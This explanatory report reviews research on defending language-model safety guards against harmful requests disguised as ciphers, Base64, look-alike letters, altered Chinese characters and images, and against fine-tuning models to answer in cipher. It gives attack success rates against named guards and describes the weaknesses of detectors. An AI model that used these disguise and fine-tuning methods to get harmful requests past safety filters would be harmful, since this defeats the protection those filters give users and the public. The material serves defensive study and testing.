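In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of decoding before the safety check to protect two models that accept both text and images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Each model decoded its own input. It first transcribed any text in an image, then restated the request in plain English under instructions not to answer it. One of five guards then checked the result.

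Five of the eleven disguises were text: set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 and computer code. The other six put the request into an image. Only Base64 resembles letter substitution, and only loosely, because the output for a letter depends on its position and its neighbours. The two V's in "VGVh", for example, come from different parts of "Tea". The software also included a Caesar shift, but Zhang and colleagues report no results for it. The suite did not include homoglyphs. The study is therefore evidence about the general defence, not about the two mappings in this report.

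The Base64 results show why a fixed program is preferable when one exists. Neither model restored any of the 100 requests, while an ordinary decoder exactly recovered all 120 stored strings that Zhang and colleagues checked. The models' failure did little harm, since Qwen gave a harmful answer to only 1% of the Base64 requests even with no guard.

To measure success, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker would use whichever disguise worked. Let s(a, b) be 1 if disguise a gets a harmful answer to request b, and 0 otherwise. The best-of-suite rate over a set B of requests is

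best-of-suite rate = (1/|B|) × Σ maxₐ s(a, b),

where the sum runs over the requests in B. An average over disguises can look much better than this rate. With WildGuard, one of the five guards, checking recovered versions, each disguise worked on about 11% of requests on average, but at least one of the eleven worked on 68%. If eleven disguises each succeeded 11% of the time, independently of one another, the expected figure would be 1 − 0.89¹¹ ≈ 72%, so a gap of this size is no surprise.

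The table gives Qwen's results in percent. "Success" is the best-of-suite rate on 100 harmful requests, and "refused" is the share of 600 harmless test inputs that the guard blocked or the model declined. "Both" means the guard checked the plain-English restatement and the text it was made from, which for images was the transcription.

| Guard | Success: original | Success: restatement | Success: both | Refused: original | Refused: restatement | Refused: both |
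|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 | 68 | 43 | 48 | 62 | 83 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 68 | 50 | 49 | 62 | 83 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 | 71 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 85 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 78 | 49 | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 81 | 58 | 44 | 47 | 62 |

Without a guard, the success rate was 89%. Checking both versions lowered the rate with every guard, on InternVL3 as well. But no guard brought it below 43% on either model, and the guard that lowered it most also blocked or lost most of the harmless requests. Adding a second defence, which paraphrases the request several times and takes a vote on the answers, lowered the success rate with WildGuard to 30%, but refusals were still at 84%.

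These refusal rates don't apply to ordinary users, because the test used a collection of harmless requests that models find hard to tell from harmful ones. Qwen refused about 26% of these requests with no guard in place.

Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of the requests disguised as code when it checked the originals, but 21% when it checked only Qwen's restatements. The restatements described the programming task and left out the harmful part. This is direct evidence for having the guard check the original as well.

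The code disguise also strongly influenced the overall conclusions. With all eleven disguises included, checking the restatement alone brought no statistically clear improvement in any of the ten pairs of guard and model, while adding the second check did so in eight. Without the code disguise, checking the restatement alone brought a statistically clear improvement in nine pairs, and adding the second check did so in two. Checking a single recovered version may therefore help much more than the table suggests when a model can restate the disguised text faithfully. The individual figures are also uncertain by 8 to 10 points, and rewording the recovery instructions changed one success rate by 17 points.

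A larger decoder was not clearly better. Zhang and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter decoder with a 70-billion-parameter one on nine of the disguises. With the larger one, success with image disguises fell, but success with text disguises rose from 9% to 16% for WildGuard and from 14% to 25% for GuardReasoner-VL.

### Altered Chinese characters

A guard can decode a text correctly and still misjudge it. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate decoding errors from errors of judgment, using Chinese texts with altered characters, some of them abusive. Many Chinese characters consist of simpler parts. The character 加 ("add") can be written as its two components, 力 and 口 (decomposition), or with the similar-looking Japanese characters カ and ロ (cross-script substitution). The second method is closely related to swapping Latin letters for Cyrillic ones.

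A fixed table can't safely undo decomposition. In 巧克力口味, the Chinese for "chocolate flavour", 力 and 口 are next to each other only by chance. A program that always joined them into 加 would produce 巧克加味, which makes no sense, so the decoder has to identify where words begin and end.

Wang and colleagues started from 980 texts and altered the words that decided whether a text was harmful, the words around them, or both. They kept only substitutions that people could read. Two annotators who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them. Twelve recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then classified the original and altered texts as hostile, abusive, benign or dependent on context. This gave 176,916 comparisons.

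The alterations increased missed harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and false alarms by 4.7. Of the decisions that had been correct on the original text, 75.7% remained correct:

| Part of the text altered | Correct decisions that remained correct |
|---|---|
| Surrounding words only | 81.6% |
| Decisive words only | 77.3% |
| Both | 68.3% |

Nearly a quarter of the correct decisions became wrong, but overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so some wrong decisions must have become correct. Part of the change is therefore instability, not just failure to read.

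To find where the models failed, Wang and colleagues required each one to report the characters it saw, the message it recovered and its verdict. They then recorded the first of these that didn't match the reference answer. Depending on how strictly they compared the texts, 17% to 34% of responses first went wrong in reading the characters, 10% to 15% in recovering the message, and 27% to 39% in judging it. A response with a reading error counts as a reading failure even if its verdict was right.

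The share for judgement looks high partly because the texts were hard to judge even without a disguise. In a smaller, more tightly matched set, the models agreed with the reference label on only about 65% of the unaltered texts. Human annotators also disagreed often before they settled on the labels, with an agreement score of 0.33, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the errors in judgement would therefore have occurred without any disguise, and decoding the text would not remove them.

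Warning the models about altered characters hardly helped. In the smaller set, it raised the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after cross-script substitution in text from 76.2% to 77.6%. Showing the same characters as an image without a warning worked slightly better, at 80.7%, but images made decomposed characters harder to handle.

### Costs and replies

A look-alike table made for English also changes genuine words in other alphabets, as when it turned the Russian роса into "poca". If the program replaced the user's message with the result, the model would receive a corrupted request. The program can avoid this by changing only a copy made for the guard. The guard also checks the original, which still contains the Russian word as written.

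The damaged copy could still cause a false alarm. A program could reduce this risk by converting only words that mix alphabets, but it would miss "ѕсоре", which looks like "scope" but is written entirely in Cyrillic. Blocking every unusual spelling would be worse, and Wang and colleagues warn against it because dialect, creative typography and mixed alphabets are not harmful in themselves.

Blocking a request only when a guard flags both the original and the recovered version is more lenient than checking the recovered version alone, because it can never block anything that the single check would allow. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks succeeded under this rule 76% of the time with WildGuard and 88% with GuardReasoner-VL, about the same as with no recovery. Although the rule might be expected to avoid false alarms, more than half of the harmless requests still went unanswered.

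Checking the original can cause false alarms, because odd characters sometimes make a harmless text look suspicious. When Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human writing, one detector labelled 98% of it as machine-written. Removing the characters brought the figure back to 1%. If a guard blocks a request when any version looks harmful, a false alarm on the original blocks the request even if the cleaned copy looks harmless. A guard with this weakness might do better to check only the cleaned copy when a fixed table accounts for every change, as when a program removes invisible characters that have no function in the text.

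Using a model to recover the text also takes time. The full defence in *Blind, Not Weak* made 2.2 times as many calls to the protected model as the guard alone and took 1.9 times as long. A table look-up takes almost no time by comparison, so a service can apply its tables to every request and call a model only when something suggests the text is encoded.

Wrong recoveries are harder to deal with. In Maddula's test, Mistral 7B falsely reported decoding several harmful Base64 requests and answered made-up ones instead, in one case with a recipe for tomato sauce. A guard would find nothing harmful in such a recovery. Overall, the restatements in *Blind, Not Weak* preserved the original request in 42% of cases for Qwen and 51% for InternVL3.

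For a fixed encoding such as Base64, a program can catch these errors by encoding the recovered text again and comparing the result with what the user sent. The tomato sauce text would not match. For a keyed substitution, the same check catches miscopied letters but not a wrong key. The check doesn't work for set theory or classical Chinese because there is no single correct encoding to compare against.

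If no recovery passes the check, the developer has to decide whether to block the request or let it through. Blocking it stops people from sharing puzzles, computer code and damaged text. Letting it through is fairly safe if the model can't read it either, but the model may decode more while reasoning at length about its answer than it did when quickly recovering the text for the guard. The developer could instead send the model only the version that the guard approved, so that both work from the same text, but then a user who asked for a translation of the Cyrillic word роса would get a translation of the Latin "poca".

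## Detecting encoded text without decoding it

A guard can often tell that a text is encoded even when it can't recover the original. It can catch many look-alike letters by checking for words that mix alphabets, and it can catch most substitutions from letter statistics once a text has more than a few dozen letters. These checks take little computation, so a service can use them to choose which requests to decode and check again. Encoding is a poor reason to block a request, because people also send encoded text for harmless purposes.

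### Words that mix alphabets

The Unicode Consortium defines a test for whether a string mixes scripts. Unicode's database lists the scripts that use each character, and a string is mixed if no script appears on the lists for all its characters. Digits, punctuation and other shared characters count as belonging to every script, so they never cause a mismatch.

In "Tеа is аt fоur.", three of the four words mix Latin and Cyrillic letters. Checking for mixed scripts doesn't require a table of look-alikes, so it also catches look-alikes missing from a decoder's table. A program should check each word separately, because an ordinary sentence can contain whole words in different scripts, as in "The Russian for dew is роса."

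The table shows how five of the Consortium's examples fare.

| String | Characters | Scripts shared by all characters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | All Latin | Latin | Passes |
| СігсӀе | All Cyrillic | Cyrillic | Passes |
| Сirсlе | Three Cyrillic, three Latin | None | Mixed |
| Circ1e | Latin letters and a digit | Latin | Passes |
| 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | Mathematical letters | Every script | Passes |

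Four of the strings look like "Circle" without being the ordinary word, and the test catches only one of them. The mathematical letters pass because Unicode treats them as characters shared between scripts, but NFKC turns them into ordinary letters. The all-Cyrillic string is harder to detect because every letter is a normal letter of a single script. The Consortium calls this a whole-script confusable, and its example "ѕсоре" passes the test for the same reason.

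A program can also check whether a string has a lookalike in another script. This catches the Cyrillic "ѕсоре", but it also flags the ordinary English word "scope", because the two look the same. The Consortium warns that the check is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings, and it suggests considering context. For example, the Cyrillic lookalike of "circle" is normal in a web address before the Russian ending .рф but suspicious before .com.

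The neighbouring words in an English sentence could provide this context, but a program that used them would also flag роса. One of the Consortium's optional checks tests whether at least one language uses all the characters in a string. "ѕсоре" passes because all five letters are in the Macedonian alphabet. A dictionary would work better here, since роса is a real word and "ѕсоре" is not.

Mixed scripts also have innocent uses. The Consortium's examples include "Toys-Я-Us" and "Teχ", and the unit μm mixes scripts if someone types it with a Greek letter. The Consortium's stricter settings still allow Latin letters alongside Japanese, Chinese or Korean ones. A looser setting adds most other widely used scripts but leaves out Greek and Cyrillic, presumably because so many of their letters look Latin.

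Digits need a separate test. The Bengali digit four, ৪, looks like an 8. To find such lookalikes, a program converts every digit in the text to the zero of its number system and checks whether it gets more than one kind of zero. This catches "1৪", but a lone ৪ passes because there is no other digit to compare it with.

### The index of coincidence

None of these tests detects a letter substitution, which uses ordinary Latin letters throughout. The index of coincidence can help. It is the probability that two letters picked from different places in the text are the same:

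IC = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where nᵢ is the number of times letter i occurs and N is the total number of letters. Ordinary English has an index of about 0.067. If all 26 letters were equally likely, it would be 1/26, or about 0.038.

The harmless sentence "Tea is at four, and there will be cake and fresh bread in the garden if the rain stops." has 67 letters, including ten e's and eight a's. The sum of nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) over all the letters is 294, and 67 × 66 is 4,422, so its index of coincidence is 294/4,422 ≈ 0.066.

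A one-to-one letter substitution leaves this number unchanged, so the index can't be used to tell the sentence from its encoded form. Moving every letter three places along the alphabet turns the ten e's into ten h's and the eight a's into eight d's, but the counts in the formula are still ten and eight.

Letter sequences can reveal that a text is encoded. In ordinary English, the ten pairs th, he, in, er, an, re, on, at, en and nd make up about a fifth of all pairs of neighbouring letters within words. The example sentence has 48 neighbouring pairs in total, and the table shows how many are among these ten before and after encoding.

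| Text | Index of coincidence | Common English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | 0.066 | 18 of 48 |
| Three-place shift | 0.066 | 0 of 48 |
| Shannon's key | 0.066 | 0 of 48 |
| Vigenère, keyword GAH | 0.049 | 4 of 48 |
| Random letters, expected | 0.038 | 0.7 of 48 |

A high index with very few common pairs suggests a letter substitution. The Vigenère cipher lowers the index because it gives each letter up to three substitutes, which evens out the letter counts. An index close to 0.038 suggests a cipher with a longer keyword or random data, such as a password.

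Plain text in another language can give the same result as a letter substitution. French, for example, has a higher index of coincidence than English and different common letter pairs. A multilingual service therefore needs letter-pair statistics for every language its users write in, or it will mistake plain text in some of those languages for ciphertext.

### Short texts

The original example, "Tea is at four.", has eleven letters. Only t and a occur twice, so its index is 4/110 ≈ 0.036, slightly below the value for random letters. Changing one word gives "Tea is at five.", an equally ordinary English sentence in which e and i also occur twice, so the index doubles to 8/110 ≈ 0.073.

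The chance variation depends on the number of pairs of letters that can be compared, M = N(N − 1)/2. For random letters, the standard deviation of the index is

√((1/26) × (25/26) / M) ≈ √(0.037 / M).

This gives 0.026 for 11 letters, 0.009 for 30 and 0.004 for 67. The difference between English and random letters is about 0.028, which is roughly one standard deviation at 11 letters, three at 30 and seven at 67. English texts also differ from one another, which makes short ones even harder to classify. Pair counts are also less reliable for short texts. "Tea is at four." contains only one of the ten common pairs, "at", and its shifted form contains none.

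Trained classifiers also do worse on short texts. *Classifying World War II Era Ciphers with Machine Learning* (2023) tested whether a program could identify which cipher had produced a text, a task where guessing would be right about 20% of the time. With letter pairs as input, one classifier was right 78.1% of the time on 1,000 characters, 68.5% on 300 and 52.7% on 50. A neural network's accuracy was erratic: 93.8% on 1,000 characters, no better than guessing on 950, and 69.9% on 500.

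Below about 30 letters, an unknown substitution is hard to detect and may have several solutions. But a model that can decode Rot13 can read a single word of it, so a text can be too short for these statistics and still be readable to the model. A spelling check would flag "irxu" because it is not an English word, but it would also flag names, typing errors and product codes.

### Whether language models recognise a cipher

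A language model might recognise encoded text without any of these statistics. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions*, tested a harder version of this task, identifying which of seven computer-era encryption methods had produced a file. The methods were AES-128, AES-256, DES, 3DES, ChaCha20, RSA and ML-KEM, none of which is a letter substitution.

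Ibrahim and Salama ran their main test on Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Nemotron Super, using 127 files. Guessing would score 14.3%. Some prompts included a file name that revealed the answer, such as one beginning "AES-256". Ibrahim and Salama also tested an agent that could run programs to analyse the files.

| What the system received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models: ciphertext and file name | 71.7% |
| Models: ciphertext only | 30.8% |
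| Agent: ciphertext and file name | 92.9% |
| Agent: ciphertext only | 41.3% |

The models therefore got most of their correct answers from the file name. They didn't use it reliably, since a simple program that searched the names for the method scored 100%. GPT-OSS, with 120 billion parameters, did much better than the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 when both had the name (80.3% against 45.7%), but only slightly better without it (30.7% against 24.4%).

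Ibrahim and Salama compared these scores with that of a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It scored 69.2% on 7,000 files. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like. The random forest had learned from thousands of labelled examples and received measurements such as file size and the randomness of the bytes, while the language models received only the ciphertext written out as text. The scores also come from different sets of files.

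Much of the random forest's success came from clues such as file size. DES encrypts data in blocks of 8 bytes and AES in blocks of 16, so a file's length often narrows down the method. A fixed rule based only on length scored 46.4% on the 127 files, better than any of the three models. Such clues are easy to disturb. When Ibrahim and Salama added sixteen zero bytes to the start of each file, the random forest's prediction changed for 76.1% of them.

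They also conclude that making a model reason step by step does not help. But in that test they applied a fixed rule instead of running live models, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning. They limited the live answers to 512 tokens and left out the leading closed models because of cost.

The result has limited relevance to guards. Good modern encryption produces bytes that look random, which leaves a reader little to recognise, while a letter substitution keeps the uneven letter counts of the original language. A guard also only needs to notice that something is encoded, not name the method. ACTS did not test this, because every file in it was encrypted.

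### Filters that flag cipher-like text

At least one company's filters react to text that merely looks encoded. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* explains why the filters on that model, a 2025 version of Claude, sometimes block harmless messages. The filters are meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they are also sensitive to patterns that resemble attempts to hide a request, including Base64, hexadecimal sequences and git commit hashes. Programmers often paste commit hashes, which are hexadecimal strings that each identify one version of a program's code, into messages.

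The page says the filters can flag legitimate requests. It advises users to avoid cipher-like content or, where they need it, to explain how and why they are using it. The version for developers, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, suggests considering whether the encoded content is essential, recording blocked requests to look for patterns, and retrying automatically with the older Sonnet 4.

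The harmless Rot13 message that Sweigart sent to Opus 4.6 in April 2026 seems to have caused a false alarm of this kind. The filter paused the chat with a notice that its safety measures occasionally stop normal, safe conversations. The notice offered to continue with Sonnet 4, but when Sweigart accepted, that model replied that it was unable to respond. The encoding is the likely cause because the notice linked to the guidance on cipher-like content, but the link isn't proof. A single message also isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

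According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a request to the newer Claude models Fable 5 or 5.1 is flagged, an Opus model normally answers instead, and the chat pauses only if the user has turned this switching off. A false alarm therefore disrupts the user less than it did Sweigart, unless the second model's filters also block the request.

The page lists the subjects that cause a switch, such as offensive cybersecurity and much of biology. It doesn't mention encoded text, but the newer filters may still take it into account. They also check files and web search results, so a hash in an attached document could in principle cause a switch even if the user never typed one.

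### A base-rate calculation with invented numbers

How useful an alarm is depends on what share of encoded requests are harmful. In an example with invented numbers, a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 hide a harmful request and 20,000 contain harmless encoded text such as hashes and puzzles. A detector flags 95% of the harmful ones, 90% of the harmless encoded ones and 0.1% of everything else. A second check tries to decode each flagged text and judges the result, blocking 90% of the harmful requests that reach it and 1% of the harmless ones.

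| Kind of request | Received | Flagged as encoded | Blocked after the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised and harmful | 100 | 95 | 86 |
| Encoded and harmless | 20,000 | 18,000 | 180 |
| Ordinary | 979,900 | 980 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 19,075 | 276 |

If the service blocked every flagged request, the share of blocked requests that were harmful would be

95 / 19,075 ≈ 0.5%.

It would turn away about 200 harmless requests for each harmful one. A better detector of encoding would hardly change this, because it would still detect encoding rather than harm. Even a perfect one would flag all 20,100 encoded requests, of which 100, again about 0.5%, would be harmful.

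With the second check, the service blocks 276 requests, 31% of which are harmful. It blocks far fewer harmless requests but lets through 14 harmful ones instead of 5. The better policy depends on how much damage a missed request could do. A filter against weapons of mass destruction might reasonably produce many more false alarms than one against insults.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the users. It would be smaller on a site for programmers, where harmless encoded text would be more common.

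### Models fine-tuned on encoded data

Many companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). A customer could use this to teach the model to handle harmful requests in a form that the provider's filters can't read. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) presents CIFR, a benchmark for defences against such attacks.

CIFR includes harmless and harmful fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The harmless ones learned general conversation, knowledge about proteins, or answers from a stronger model. The seven harmful ones each learned a different encoding. Three used letter substitutions with random keys, two used other fixed codes for letters, and two hid words inside ordinary-looking text. CIFR omits two more complicated ciphers because the model could not produce harmful answers in them. Smaller models were much worse at reasoning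 in cipher, so the danger from such encodings grows as models improve.

The proposed defence is a linear probe. It takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) for the last token at the 32nd layer, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The provider chooses the score at which to block a request. The probe adds almost no computation.

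The researchers trained one probe on activations from several fine-tuned models, four of which had learned an encoding. They then tested the probe on models that had learned the other three encodings. The table compares the probe with three alternatives on harmful requests in these unseen encodings.

| Method | Letter substitution, new key | Words hidden in text | Keyed Polybius square |
|---|---|---|---|
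| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Separate Claude model from 2024 | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model checking itself | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Ordinary moderation filter | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The accuracy of over 99% in the paper's summary is the probe's average across all seven encodings, and its accuracy on the unseen letter substitution was lower. The probe's main advantage is that it is more consistent than the separate Claude model, which caught every request in both letter codes but missed nearly a fifth of those hidden in ordinary text, and caught only 45.8% on a similar hiding scheme from the probe's training set. Asking the fine-tuned model to check itself has a more basic weakness, because the attacker chose its training data and could have taught it to give the wrong verdict.

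The unseen encodings partly resembled the probe's training data, which included two letter substitutions with other keys and another scheme for hiding words. The keyed Polybius square, which the paper counts as a new family, also replaces each letter with a fixed code. The probe needed to train on at least one encoding, because a probe trained only on plain text did much worse on encoded requests.

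A larger problem is that all the encoded test requests were harmful and the harmless ones were in plain text, so a probe that had learned only to recognise encoding would have scored just as well as one that recognised harm. The paper reports that new probes still worked almost as well after the researchers removed the first hundred directions in the activations that predicted harm. The researchers take this as evidence that the model represents harm in many ways at once. But encoded and plain text probably also differ in many ways inside a model, so the same result could occur if the probes recognised only encoding. Testing the probe on harmless sentences in the same ciphers would settle whether it recognises harm or only encoding.

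The probe classified at least 99.6% of harmless plain text correctly in every test. With an error rate of 0.4%, it would still raise 4,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

The researchers also did not test adaptive attacks, by attackers who know about the probe and try to evade it. This matters more here than for most filters because an attacker who fine-tunes a model also changes the activations the probe relies on.
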